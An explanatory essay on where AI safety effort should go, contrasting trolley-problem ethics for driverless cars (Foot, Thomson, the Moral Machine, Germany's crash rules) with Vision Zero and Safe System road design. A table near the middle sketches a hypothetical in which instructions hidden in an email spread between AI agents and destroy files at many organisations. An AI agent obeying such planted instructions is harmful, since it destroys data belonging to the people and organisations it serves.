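# Moral dilemmas or safer systems: where AI safety effort should go

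## Forced choices, ordinary errors and safety by design

AI safety is the study and practice of keeping artificial intelligence systems from doing harm. Alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue what its designers intend, is the best-known part of a much wider field. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as disruption of the labour market. Malfunctions include both unreliability and loss of control, in which a system escapes its operators' control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which draws on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, divides the research under four headings: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems after release, and preparing society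 for the failures that get through. The fourth became a separate heading only this year, because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. Much of the newest work concerns AI agents, systems that can take actions such as reading a user's files, sending email or running programs without anyone approving each step.

Nobody can work on every AI safety problem at once, and people disagree about where to start. Public discussion of dangerous machines has often focused on cases where the machine cannot avoid hurting someone and has to choose whom. Road-safety policymakers, who have dealt with dangerous machines for much longer, came to start from everyday mistakes. Other people start from the worst possible outcome.

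### The trolley problem

In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, the Oxford philosopher Philippa Foot (1967) imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track onto another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and anyone on the track the tram enters will die. She compared this with a second case, in which a mob holding five hostages demands a culprit for a crime, and a judge can save the hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In both cases one death would save five people. Yet most people say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man, and are appalled at what the judge would have to do. Foot took both verdicts for granted and looked for the principle behind them.

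Foot was testing the doctrine of double effect, which Catholic writers used in arguing about abortion. It holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect, even though it would be wrong to intend that harm as a goal or as a means. The doctrine fits the two cases well, because the driver doesn't need the man on the track to die, whereas the judge needs his victim dead. Foot nevertheless thought the explanation was wrong. She proposed instead a distinction between negative duties, such as the duty not to injure people, and positive duties to help them, with the negative ones generally stricter. The driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as he can, but the judge would be injuring one man in order to help others.

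Foot compared the two explanations using a case where they lead to different conclusions. Suppose a hospital can save five patients by making a gas, but the process releases lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient whom nobody can move. The sixth patient's death would be purely a side effect, so the doctrine gives no obvious reason to object. Foot still found making the gas objectionable, and the duty not to injure explains why.

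The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson named the puzzle in 1976, as Lillehammer recounts in the essay collection *The Trolley Problem*. Thomson (1985) then argued against Foot's solution in a paper also called *The Trolley Problem*. On her reading, the solution rests on the claim that killing one person is worse than letting five die. That claim explains why a surgeon may not cut up a healthy visitor to supply organs to five dying patients, a case she called Transplant. But suppose the trolley's driver has fainted and a passer-by is standing next to the switch. A passer-by who does nothing merely lets five people die. If Foot's claim were true, the passer-by would therefore have to leave the switch alone, but Thomson thought it clear that turning the trolley was permissible.

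Thomson also tested whether the difference is that the surgeon uses the visitor's body, while the passer-by would be just as happy if the side track were empty. She bent the side track into a loop, so that only the one man's body stops the trolley from coming back at the five. The passer-by now needs him there, but Thomson still could not believe that an extra bit of track made a major moral difference. She never found a settled answer. Graham, in *Thomson's Trolley Problem*, notes that she eventually decided she had been wrong to reject Foot's solution, and argues that this change of mind was a mistake.

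Both philosophers fixed the outcomes in advance to isolate a single moral difference, not to give practical advice. Foot acknowledged that "in real life the certainties postulated by philosophers hardly ever exist." Lillehammer points out that "trolley problem" has since acquired a looser sense, covering any schematic story in which a few people choose among a few actions with known results. The problem reached the car industry mostly in this looser sense.

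### From trams to cars

In 2013, when companies such as Google were testing driverless cars on public roads, the philosopher Patrick Lin brought the trolley problem into the discussion with an essay in The Atlantic, *The Ethics of Autonomous Cars*. He argued that a human driver who swerves the wrong way in a split second can expect forgiveness, but a programmer has time to think and so bears more responsibility for the result. Lin (2016), in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, offered a starker case. A car must swerve into an eight-year-old girl or an 80-year-old grandmother, and if it does neither it will kill both. Lin called this a "forced choice between two evils". In a forced choice, every available action harms someone and the agent must pick one. An applied trolley problem is a forced choice posed for a real machine, usually as an unavoidable crash with two options.

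The format spread quickly. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) describes a version in which a child runs into the road just before a tunnel, and the car can either stay on course, probably killing the child, or hit the tunnel entrance and kill its occupant. News coverage of the ethics of automated vehicles often began with a similar scenario. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) surveyed the public and found strong agreement that it would be more moral for a car to sacrifice its own passengers to save a greater number of people. Their work began a line of survey research that later produced the Moral Machine, a very large online experiment.

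In 2012, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith used a variation of the trolley case to argue that engineers should not presume to know the one right answer. By 2015 he was tired of the dilemma, and in Robohub's *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley* he reported that journalists, regulators and academics had lately asked him "who to kill" more than any other question. He added that an influential working group he belonged to had briefly listed the trolley problem among the most significant barriers to fully automated vehicles. Edmonds (2025) writes in *Thought experiment 10* that the dilemma has left academia altogether and become a "runaway meme".

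In the original tram problem, Foot and Thomson compared pairs of cases to explain verdicts that most people already shared. The driverless-car version is usually a single case whose verdict people dispute, and somebody is supposed to write the answer into software.

### Vision Zero and the Safe System

In October 1997, Sweden's parliament passed, by a large majority, a road traffic bill based on Vision Zero, the goal that eventually nobody should be killed or seriously injured in road traffic. Tingvall and Haworth (1999) explain in *Vision Zero* that road users must still follow the rules, but if they fail to, through ignorance, unwillingness or inability, the system's designers must take further steps to prevent deaths and serious injuries. Because crashes will still happen under Vision Zero, designers must choose speeds and road layouts that keep crash forces below what the human body can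 tolerate. Tingvall and Haworth accept that a safe intersection might even have more accidents than a less safe one. They do not discuss whom a driver ought to hit. The Safe System approach applies the same idea to design. Its principles, according to the International Transport Forum's *The Safe System approach*, are that people make mistakes, that bodies tolerate only limited force, that users and designers share responsibility, and that every part of the system needs strengthening so that people stay protected if one part fails. The United States has also adopted the approach, and U.S. DOT's *What Is a Safe System Approach?* emphasizes redundancy, meaning several layers of protection.

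### Four things that "edge case" blurs

People who work on driverless cars or AI agents often call a troublesome situation an edge case. The term lumps together at least four kinds of situation that call for different kinds of work.

| | What defines it | On the road | An AI agent handling files and email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Every available action harms someone, and the agent must pick one | A child runs out before a tunnel, and the car can hit the child or the wall | A disk is failing, and there is time to copy only one of two clients' records |
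| Long-tail case | The situation is rare or unfamiliar, and the system may mishandle it | Cones close the lane, the signal stays green, and a worker waves traffic onto the wrong side of the road | The user wants all old mail deleted, but a court has ordered the firm to keep one folder |
| Ordinary error | The mistake is of a common, foreseeable kind | The car drifts out of its lane | The agent sends a contract to the wrong one of two people called Anna |
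| Catastrophe | The harm is extremely large or impossible to reverse | An attacker takes control of a whole fleet of networked cars at once | Instructions hidden in one email spread from agent to agent and destroy files at thousands of organisations, hospitals among them |

The road closure is not a dilemma, though it is rare and a car may never have encountered that combination of cones, green light and waving worker. The car can slow down, stop if it has to, and follow the worker's directions when the way is clear, and nobody gets hurt. If it drives into the cones, the fault is in its perception or planning, and a better theory of whose life counts for more would not have helped. The same is true of the folder under the court order. The difficulty is entirely in recognising the problem, and an agent that does so leaves the folder alone and asks the user.

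Choices between harms are not always rare. Foot mentions a hospital that cannot spare a whole ward for one dangerously ill patient when ambulances arrive from a multiple crash, which is a hard but ordinary decision. Lin gives the example of a driver who meets a deer and may have to choose between braking hard in front of a truck, swerving into a ditch and carrying straight on. Experts estimate that deer cause more than a million car accidents a year in the United States. Whether the driver faces a forced choice depends on how strictly the term is defined. The driver is usually choosing among risks and everyone may escape unharmed, whereas harm is certain in the tunnel case. Forced choices are everywhere in traffic if any choice among risks counts, but very rare if harm has to be certain whatever the driver does. Much of the disagreement over their importance comes from this difference in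 definition.

The four rows can also overlap, since they sort events by different features: the options available, how familiar the situation is, the kind of mistake, and the size of the harm. An ordinary error, such as one careless line in a routine software update, can cause a catastrophe if it is sent to every car in a fleet on the same night. Lin worried about "mega-accidents" among networked cars in his essay for The Atlantic, though he had hacking in mind.

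Of the four, ordinary errors are the most visible in AI systems today. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the failures that Bengio and colleagues describe include fabricated information, flawed code and misleading medical advice, and no combination of current methods eliminates them entirely. Agents make this worse because they leave people less time to step in before a mistake does damage. If a chatbot confuses the two Annas, the user may notice the mistake in its answer, whereas the agent has already sent the contract.

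### What "attention" covers, and three views of where it should go

People who complain that a danger gets too much or too little attention may be talking about researchers' time, money, the tests a system has to pass, the rules that governments and companies write, or public debate. These don't always rise and fall together. Smith's experience with the "who to kill" question is decent evidence about public debate and about what regulators were curious about in 2014, but it doesn't show how many hours Google's engineers spent on the question, which may have been very few. Similarly, the priorities that Casper and Mindermann set out are evidence of what many researchers think deserves funding, rather than a record of where the funding went. An hour that an engineer spends on one problem can't be spent on another, whereas a magazine article about a child and a tunnel doesn't reduce brake testing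 unless it changes what regulators or employers ask for.

Three positions on where the effort should go run through the debate.

People who prioritize forced choices argue that machines acting among people will sometimes have to choose who is harmed, and that their builders make that choice in advance. They want researchers and the public to work out those decisions openly before the machines are widely used.

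People who put the surrounding system first think most harm comes from ordinary errors, which people and machines will keep making however good they get. They therefore want effort to go into speed limits, barriers, permissions, backups and oversight, so that mistakes do little damage.

People who put catastrophes first argue that a few possible outcomes are so large or irreversible that they may outweigh all everyday harm combined. They would spend the next hour or dollar preventing those outcomes, even if each is unlikely and none has happened yet.

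## The case for studying forced choices, and its critics

### Why someone has to decide in advance

When a driverless car is about to crash, it will do something, even if its engineers never thought about whom it might hit. Chris Gerdes, a Stanford engineer who has worked on the problem with Ford, makes this point in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023). He accepts that manufacturers are trying to make cars safe, not to solve trolley problems. But their rules will still determine where the car goes when a collision is unavoidable, so he thinks it is fair to ask what those rules will make it do. People who prioritize forced choices want to settle that question openly before anyone dies. They have some reason to hurry, since every car running the same software will respond the same way.

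Dilemmas are also an easy way to discover that a sensible-sounding rule is wrong. In *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, the transport researcher Noah Goodall imagines a car programmed to maximize safety that has to hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. The car would always hit the rider with the helmet, who is more likely to survive, and many people would think it unfair to penalize someone for taking a precaution.

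In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) uses an example to argue against simply minimizing harm. A motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. An automated car can either brake, letting him slide into the pedestrians and kill them, or accelerate into him, killing him but leaving them unharmed. Keeling thinks the car may brake, because requiring it to kill the motorcyclist would be too demanding. If Keeling is right, something besides the amount of harm matters, perhaps the difference between doing harm and allowing it.

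Public acceptance is another reason to study these cases. If people dislike how driverless cars handle unavoidable crashes, they may refuse to use them and so lose whatever safety the cars offer. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, recounts a survey in which people wanted other people's cars to minimize total harm but their own car to protect its occupants. A rule that people favor in a survey could therefore still deter them from buying a car that follows it.

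### The Moral Machine

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, tried to measure what the public would accept. Their website opened in June 2016 and eventually ran in ten languages. Visitors saw pictures of two possible outcomes of an unavoidable accident with a driverless car and clicked on the one they preferred. In one example, the car's brakes have failed. If it stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills the man, woman and boy riding in it.

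Some 2.3 million volunteers took part, according to Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*. They made 39.61 million decisions, from 233 countries and territories. Each session presented 13 dilemmas. One was completely random, and the other 12 tested six features of the victims: species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status. The software also varied whether the car had to swerve, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. It could generate about 26 million different dilemmas. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could use conjoint analysis to estimate how much each one mattered on average across all the others.

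The strongest preferences were for saving people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing younger characters was 49 percentage points higher than for older ones, roughly as if people saved the young three times out of four. Participants had weaker but clear preferences for women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people. Almost half a million participants answered questions about their age, education, sex, income, politics and religion. None of these traits split people into groups with opposite preferences. For instance, men and women both favoured sparing women, though women did so more strongly.

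Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues compared the 130 with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters. The Western cluster included North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one included Latin America, France and some places under French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. People from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. In countries with more economic inequality, participants treated rich and poor characters less equally. That result should worry anyone who wants to program cars directly from the answers, because the preference may simply reflect an injustice people have got used to.

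The sample was enormous but self-selected. Awad and colleagues describe it as arguably close to the internet-connected, tech-savvy population interested in driverless cars. Forty million responses make the averages very precise, but they don't correct for who chose to take part. The researchers warn policymakers not to treat the results as the final word.

### Germany's rules for unavoidable crashes

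While the website was collecting answers, the German government asked a panel of 14 lawyers, philosophers, engineers, car executives and others for ethical guidelines. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) produced 20 rules. Its members wanted designers to prevent dilemmas by using better brakes and sensors, restricting cars to manageable environments, and improving the roads. If danger is still unavoidable, the car must put human life ahead of animals and property.

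The commission refused to write a complete procedure for choosing between human lives. It argued that such decisions depend on the specific situation, so nobody can program them in a way that is beyond ethical question. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several others acts unlawfully, but a court may decide afterwards that the driver was not culpable. The commission thought programmers could not easily turn such case-by-case judgments into general instructions in advance.

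The commission did rule out distinguishing between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. It also banned offsetting victims against one another, though it added that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". It isn't obvious how those two statements fit together. One reading is that engineers may choose a policy that makes injuries rarer for everyone, but may not program the car to sacrifice a particular person for others.

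Germany then put part of this into law. *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022) describes the act of July 2021 as the first comprehensive national law on autonomous driving. The act requires an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority and doesn't weigh lives by personal characteristics. The car must also be able to stop in the safest possible place and switch on its hazard lights. Kriebitz and colleagues, one of whom sat on the commission, criticize the act for leaving important questions open. The law firm CMS notes in its guide, *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*, that the act does not explicitly prohibit weighing numbers of people.

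| What differs between the victims | Moral Machine participants | 2017 commission | 2021 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| People or animals | Strongly preferred saving people | People come first | Human life has the highest priority |
| More people or fewer | Strongly preferred saving more | No offsetting of victims, but reducing injuries in general may be justifiable | No explicit ban on weighing numbers |
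| Young or old | Strongly preferred saving the young | No distinction allowed | No weighing by personal characteristics |
| Crossing legally or illegally | Moderately preferred saving those crossing legally | People who create a risk must not sacrifice people who are not involved | Unclear whether breaking a traffic rule is a personal characteristic |

The biggest conflict is over age. Awad and colleagues predicted a strong backlash when a driverless car sacrifices children in a dilemma. The commission accepted that possibility because it thought equal treatment mattered more. Its rule against considering age also has a practical advantage, since the car doesn't need to work out anyone's age in the last second before a crash.

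### Cases that may never happen

People in the car industry often reply that forced choices won't arise. Keeling reports that the philosopher Himmelreich (2018) turned this complaint into an argument about control. A car moving slowly enough to make a meaningful choice can usually avoid the collision, while one going too fast to avoid it probably can't control who gets hit. Nyholm describes a similar argument from Rebecca Davnall, who thinks that if the car is working normally and someone is inside its braking distance, braking hard is always safer than swerving.

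Keeling doubts that trolley cases are impossible. On a two-lane bridge, a bus might swerve into a car's lane, forcing the car to either brake and hit the bus or swerve and hit the side of the bridge. But he thinks trolley cases would be relevant even if they never occurred. He compares them with the ideal gas law, which describes a gas whose particles take up no space and collide perfectly elastically. No such gas exists, but physicists can use the law to learn a lot about real gases. Similarly, an imaginary crash can show whether killing someone is worse than letting someone die, and that difference may matter in real crashes too.

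This reply rebuts the claim that trolley cases are irrelevant. Philosophers learned something about killing and letting die from Foot's and Thomson's hospital cases, even though no real surgeon was considering killing a visitor for their organs. The comparison with physics is less convincing, because a physicist can measure how far a real gas departs from the law, while nobody has a comparable way to check whether a verdict about an imaginary crash applies to a messier, real one. Keeling's reply also doesn't show that the work deserves priority. If Davnall is right about braking, a better theory of forced choices would rarely change what a normally working car does.

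### Certain deaths and uncertain risks

Participants in the Moral Machine knew exactly who would die, whereas a real car's software has to work with estimates. Goodall gives the example of a car that must either change lanes or stay in its own when its software estimates a 90% chance that there is a pedestrian on the pavement ahead, a 70% chance that she will run into the road, and a 98% chance that the car's blind spot is clear. Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued in 2016 that reasoning about risks is categorically different from reasoning about known outcomes, and that trolley cases are therefore a poor model for programming cars.

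Keeling answers with standard decision theory. The car's software assigns a probability to each possible state of the world, such as the pedestrian stepping out or staying put. For each action, it multiplies the value of the outcome in each state by that state's probability and adds up the results. It then picks the action with the highest total, called the expected value. Keeling says that trolley cases help only with the values, but that engineers need those values whether or not the outcome is certain.

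A Google patent that Goodall describes shows how such values enter a car's decisions. A car is waiting behind a large truck that blocks its view of the traffic light. It could move into the left lane to see better, at a small risk of a crash. The patent gives hitting a pedestrian a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, which makes a risk penalty of 1. Being hit from behind by another vehicle has a magnitude of only 10,000 but a probability of 0.03%, so its penalty is 3. These numbers are only examples, but somebody had to decide that hitting the pedestrian was ten times as bad, and crash data could not have settled that.

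The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects to this division of labour, in which ethics deals with outcomes that are certain and decision theory adds the probabilities later. Lundgren (2020), in *Safety requirements vs. crashing ethically*, uses Hansson's work to argue that Keeling has missed the point. Hansson thinks people have a right not to be exposed to risk, though other considerations can sometimes override it. On that view, imposing a risk needs its own justification, even if nobody is hurt.

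Goodall describes a car in the middle lane of a motorway, with a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. Hitting the small car would do less damage, so the car moves slightly towards it to minimize total harm. Over millions of miles, truck drivers will have slightly fewer crashes and drivers of small cars slightly more. Nobody asked the drivers of small cars whether they agreed to this. Keeling defines outcomes broadly, so he could try to include the unfairness in the value of each outcome. But he couldn't learn from trolley cases how much weight to give it, because the people on the tracks face certain death, not a slightly raised risk. His reply therefore fails for this value, though it works for some of the others that engineers need.

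Surveys also have the problem that people's preferences between outcomes that are certain may not match their preferences between gambles. Lundgren points out that converting one into the other would require the independence axiom, under which someone who prefers A to B should also prefer a chance of A to the same chance of B when the rest of the gamble is identical. People sometimes violate this axiom in experiments. A participant who would save two adults over one child when the outcomes are certain might therefore choose differently if the car had a 30% chance of missing the adults.

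Trolley cases also leave out who is responsible. Nyholm says that students often ask whether they would go to jail for diverting the trolley, and that their teachers tell them to set the question aside. But responsibility can't be ignored in a real crash, because it may be fair for a reckless driver who caused the danger to bear more of the risk. Keeling replies that leaving out one relevant fact doesn't make the others irrelevant. He's right, but responsibility might settle so many real cases that the other facts rarely matter.

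Gerdes would settle many of these dilemmas without having the car compare people's chances of survival. If another road user runs a red light, he wants the car to do everything physically possible to avoid hitting them without steering into anyone who isn't involved. Lawlor (2022) similarly argues in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles* that a car should not swerve to avoid a person in its path unless it can do so without imposing risks on others, though he allows that it may be right to divert the original trolley. Both proposals are close to the German rule about uninvolved people, and engineers could apply them without solving the trolley problem. They are less satisfying when nobody is at fault, such as when a car's brakes fail while pedestrians are crossing with the signal. In that case, it isn't clear whether the passengers, like the pedestrians, should count as uninvolved.

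### Rules for a car that learns

Some philosophers have tried to turn their views about dilemmas into instructions that a car could follow. Derek Leben proposed that a car should estimate each person's chance of survival under every available action, and choose the action that gives the worst-off person the best chance. If swerving gives one person a 90% chance of survival and another 30%, while braking gives both 50%, Leben's rule would require the car to brake, even though swerving has the higher average.

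According to Keeling and Lundgren, Himmelreich objects that proposals like this assume a top-down design in which engineers write explicit rules. Much of modern AI is instead built from the bottom up, with neural networks that learn from large numbers of examples. Roff (2018) explains the difficulty in more detail in *The folly of trolleys*. She expected driverless cars to use a partially observed Markov decision process, a mathematical model for acting with incomplete information. The car's software keeps probabilities about what is happening around it and updates them as sensor readings arrive. It then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward over time, using a reward signal defined by its designers. A drive is a long series of such decisions, so there may be no single moment at which the car chooses between two victims.

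Engineers could try to train the car on dilemmas, but Roff says they would need hundreds or thousands of examples and would have to specify the right answer to each in advance. Philosophers don't agree on those answers. Lundgren adds that even the Moral Machine's 26 million dilemmas would be poor training data, because each is a choice between two certain outcomes.

The car may also lack the facts the rule requires. Lin's choice between an eight-year-old girl and an 80-year-old grandmother assumes the car can identify both in an instant. Better cameras might eventually solve that, but estimating survival is harder. Goodall cites research in which a 70-year-old was three times as likely to die in a comparable crash as a 20-year-old. A drunk passenger was twice as likely to die as a sober one, and a camera can't detect how much someone has drunk. Leben's rule would need good estimates of all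 this for everyone involved within a fraction of a second.

Keeling concedes all of this about crash algorithms, and calls the objection decisive against them. He defends a different use of trolley cases. Utilitarians judge actions by how much well-being they produce, but they often distinguish between what makes an action right and how people should make decisions. They may therefore advise people not to calculate the good effects of everything they do. Similarly, Keeling thinks trolley cases can show which features of a crash matter morally, even though no car will reason about trolleys. Engineers, philosophers and others can then take those features into account when they design the car.

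Keeling uses the example of a principle from the philosopher Frances Kamm. It permits saving several people by an action that also kills someone, such as diverting a trolley, but forbids killing someone merely as a means of saving the others, such as pushing a man off a bridge to stop it. Designers could discuss whether a proposed driving policy respects that distinction without putting the principle into code. Keeling's defence works, but he concedes a lot to make it. Lundgren replies that applied ethics should produce something people can apply, and that Keeling doesn't explain how to get from a principle about imaginary cases to a policy for real cars. Keeling's defence also doesn't help the Moral Machine, which collected preferences rather than principles.

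### What people prefer and what is right

Another objection is that Awad and colleagues measured opinions when the question was about ethics. Lundgren argues that if most people preferred racist policies, their preference should give us no guidance. According to Nyholm's summary, the philosopher John Harris says society should decide matters of life and death through slow legal and moral deliberation, not through gut reactions to cartoons. Roff similarly distinguishes modelling moral dilemmas from solving them.

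Part of this criticism is unfair to Awad and colleagues. They wrote that public preferences should not necessarily be the main judge of ethical policy, and that policymakers might reasonably refuse to favour children. They argued that policymakers should at least know what people think. A government that wants to treat the old and the young equally will find it easier to explain the decision if it knows how many people disagree. But that makes the survey useful mainly for public relations, which is more modest than the researchers' hope of helping to develop "global, socially acceptable principles for machine ethics".

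In Keeling's account, Himmelreich argued that trolley cases concern what an individual should do, whereas society has to find a compromise between people who disagree about ethics. Keeling agrees that the public has to accept the rules for driverless cars, but denies that public preferences alone determine what those rules should be, because there would be a reason to reject an immoral rule even if everyone agreed on it. He also notes that people widely accept laws against theft and murder, although those laws rest partly on moral arguments.

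Keeling is right on the narrow point that acceptance may be necessary but not enough. Himmelreich can still insist that somebody has to find the compromise. The German commission combined moral reasoning with compromise. Its members argued from moral and constitutional principles, ignored a popular preference they thought discriminatory, and left some of the hardest questions to later law.

### The choices that dilemmas leave out

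Himmelreich's experience suggests that philosophers might work on everyday driving situations instead. In *Why mundane situations are more complex for self-driving cars*, he recalls joining a group of engineers at Stanford and expecting to discuss whose life a car should save. The engineers wanted to talk about how a car should approach a crosswalk. At anything above walking pace, a car can't avoid hitting a child who runs out at the last second, but nobody would accept cars that always travelled that slowly. The engineers therefore have to decide how much safety to trade for mobility, and their decision could eventually affect every crosswalk in the country.

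Fairness also matters in these everyday decisions. Himmelreich cites research in Portland which found that twice as many cars passed black pedestrians waiting to cross as white ones, and that black pedestrians waited about a third longer. A car trained to imitate human drivers might do the same. A test made up only of choices between two victims could easily miss this, because the unfairness is in how long people wait at the kerb.

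Roff wants to widen the debate further to include privacy, pollution, city layout and who can afford the new services. She mentions a proposal for driverless deliveries that would mainly benefit wealthy people who already live near good shops, while people in poor neighbourhoods without supermarkets might get little from it. She complains that a dramatic question about who should die has made these choices harder to notice.

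The novelist Dorothy Allison raised a more basic criticism, which Nyholm describes. When she heard a puzzle about a single lifeboat that could save either five people or one, she refused to choose and asked why there weren't more lifeboats. The philosopher Allen Wood quotes her approvingly, and thinks the main moral question in many trolley cases is how anyone allowed the situation to arise. Roff repeats Wood's suggestions, which include safer trolleys and better signs to keep people off the tracks.

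Keeling replies that critics who complain that trolley cases won't make cars safer are judging the cases by a purpose they weren't meant to serve. That's fair as far as it goes, since philosophers can use dilemmas to test a principle while engineers improve the brakes. Allison's question is also no use to someone already in the lifeboat, but more lifeboats could have been bought beforehand. Car designers likewise have years in which to prevent a forced choice, which is also why Lin held programmers more responsible than drivers. It seems odd for designers to spend most of that time on what a car should do in the last second before a crash.

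### Would the effort save more lives elsewhere?

Lundgren makes this into an argument about priorities. It has three steps, the last of which he leaves mostly unstated:

1. The ethics of crashing matters only in crashes where the car has a substantial choice, and these are a subset of all crashes.
2. That subset is probably much smaller than the number of people whom good safety requirements could save.
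3. Other things being equal, people should work first on the question that could save more lives.

He concludes that questions about safety requirements are more pressing. These include how safe a car must be before it may be sold, how to measure its safety, and whether to compare it with today's drivers or with drivers whose cars have alcohol locks and automatic speed limits. He acknowledges that he seems to have solved a trolley problem by choosing the larger number, but replies that he is only deciding what researchers should study, so nobody is being pushed onto a track.

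The second step needs numbers, and Lundgren gives none for forced choices. He quotes an engineer who said that if the team did see a trolley problem, "that would mean you made a mistake a couple of seconds earlier". This is the impression of an insider in an industry that would like the subject dropped. Awad and colleagues think the frequency of these dilemmas is extremely hard to estimate. Drivers who die can't report whether they faced one, and survivors may not have realized they did.

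The early crashes that Nyholm describes offer a little evidence about how often cars face forced choices. In 2016 a Google car collided with a bus, and the company promised to improve how its cars predict what buses will do. The same year a man died when his Tesla, driving on Autopilot, hit a white truck that its sensors had failed to distinguish from the bright sky. In 2018 an experimental Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. Nothing in Nyholm's descriptions suggests that any of these cars had to choose between victims, and no moral rule could have helped the Tesla unless it had first detected the truck. But three crashes are far too few to establish how common such choices are, and people noticed these crashes because they were early and serious.

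Roff cites figures of over 30,000 road deaths a year in the United States, with alcohol, drugs, distraction or tiredness playing a part in more than 40% of fatal crashes. She infers that a complete switch to driverless cars could save at least 12,000 lives a year. That is optimistic, because it assumes that the cars would prevent all of those crashes and cause no new deaths. But even if they saved only a tenth as many, a better rule about forced choices would have to save one extra life in each of 1,200 crashes a year to match them. It could do so only in cases where the car had a real choice, had enough information to apply the rule, and would otherwise have chosen worse. Himmelreich's and Davnall's arguments about speed and braking suggest that such cases are uncommon. Lundgren's second step is therefore very plausible, although nobody in this debate has counted these cases.

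Awad and colleagues reply that, however rare dilemmas are, people need to agree beforehand on how to handle them. This shows that somebody should work on dilemmas, but not how much effort that work deserves. A small group might write a reasonable rule in a few months, as the German commission did in well under a year, while others work on preventing crashes.

The argument from public acceptance is a more serious threat to Lundgren's position. If a single bad crash rule made people refuse driverless cars, all the lives those cars would have saved could be lost, however rarely a car used the rule. Lundgren answers that Awad and colleagues haven't shown that people would refuse. He cites a 2014 survey about the tunnel case in which 44% of respondents thought the passenger should decide how the car responds, 33% chose lawmakers and 12% chose the manufacturer. People who want to decide may still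 be willing to ride without a say, just as they buy plenty of products whose policies they dislike. The evidence is thin on both sides. Data on what people did after a real crash would help, since survey answers about an imaginary car may be a poor guide to behavior.

Lundgren's second step also depends on a strict definition of a forced choice. The step fails if "substantial choice" covers everyday decisions such as how much room to leave a cyclist. But anyone who defends the study of dilemmas this way accepts most of what Goodall and Himmelreich wanted, because the important cases are then ordinary driving decisions with uncertain outcomes.

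### Putting dilemmas to a chatbot

A dilemma is much easier to put to a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, than to a car, because someone can type it in. The objections to the Moral Machine also apply here. In the case of the AI agent with a failing disk and time to copy only one of two clients' records, a test question provides these facts and what each client stands to lose. An agent at work would have to find all this out and might get it wrong. It might also have options that the question rules out, such as copying the most important files from each client or asking the owner what to do.

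A model's answer to the question is therefore weak evidence about what an agent would do with real files. It could still reveal something useful, such as a tendency to favour the richer client. A better test would leave a third option available without mentioning it, and check whether the agent finds it. Testers could also change details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the clients' names. If the choice changes with the order, it can't reflect a stable view about whose records matter more.

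Software agents can also avoid some forced choices more easily than cars can. A car at speed can't stop instantly, but an agent can often pause before it deletes a file or sends a payment. A rule that forbids certain actions outright is easier to follow when doing nothing is safe. With the failing disk, waiting would lose both clients' records, but a backup made the week before would have removed the dilemma.

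## How roads are designed so that mistakes do not kill

### From blaming drivers to changing designs

For much of the twentieth century, governments treated road crashes mainly as the fault of drivers. They taught people the rules, punished those who broke them and ran safety campaigns. Research seemed to support this approach, since behavioural researchers attributed about 90% of crashes to a human factor, as Matts-Åke Belin notes in a chapter of *The Vision Zero Handbook* (2023). But even if human error causes most crashes, correcting it may not be the best way to prevent deaths. When a tired driver leaves the road by mistake, whether they hit a concrete lamp post depends partly on where the road authority put it.

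In 1965 the American lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, in which he accused carmakers of selling dangerously designed cars. The book helped bring about a federal vehicle-safety law the following year and the agencies that later became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Belin adds that Olof Palme, then a Swedish minister and later prime minister, had the book translated and set up a road safety agency on the American model.

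William Haddon, a doctor who ran the American agency in its early years, gave designers a method. He thought of kinetic energy, the energy of a moving object, as the cause of injury, much as a germ is the cause of a disease. Somebody who wants to prevent the injury can therefore step in at many points. Haddon set these out in a matrix, with the time before, during and after a crash on one side and the person, the vehicle and the surroundings on the other. For a driver who falls asleep on a country road, a modern version might look like this:

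| | Person | Vehicle | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crash | The driver rests before setting out | A lane-keeping system steers the car back | A rumble strip wakes the driver |
| During the crash | The driver is wearing a seat belt | The front crumples and the airbag inflates | The car hits a flexible barrier, not a tree |
| After the crash | A passenger knows first aid | The car calls for help automatically | An ambulance and a trauma hospital are nearby |

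A campaign against tired driving helps only in the top left cell. Haddon also distinguished protections that people have to activate, such as an ordinary seat belt, from those that work whatever people do, such as an airbag. He thought the second kind was more effective and protected people more equally.

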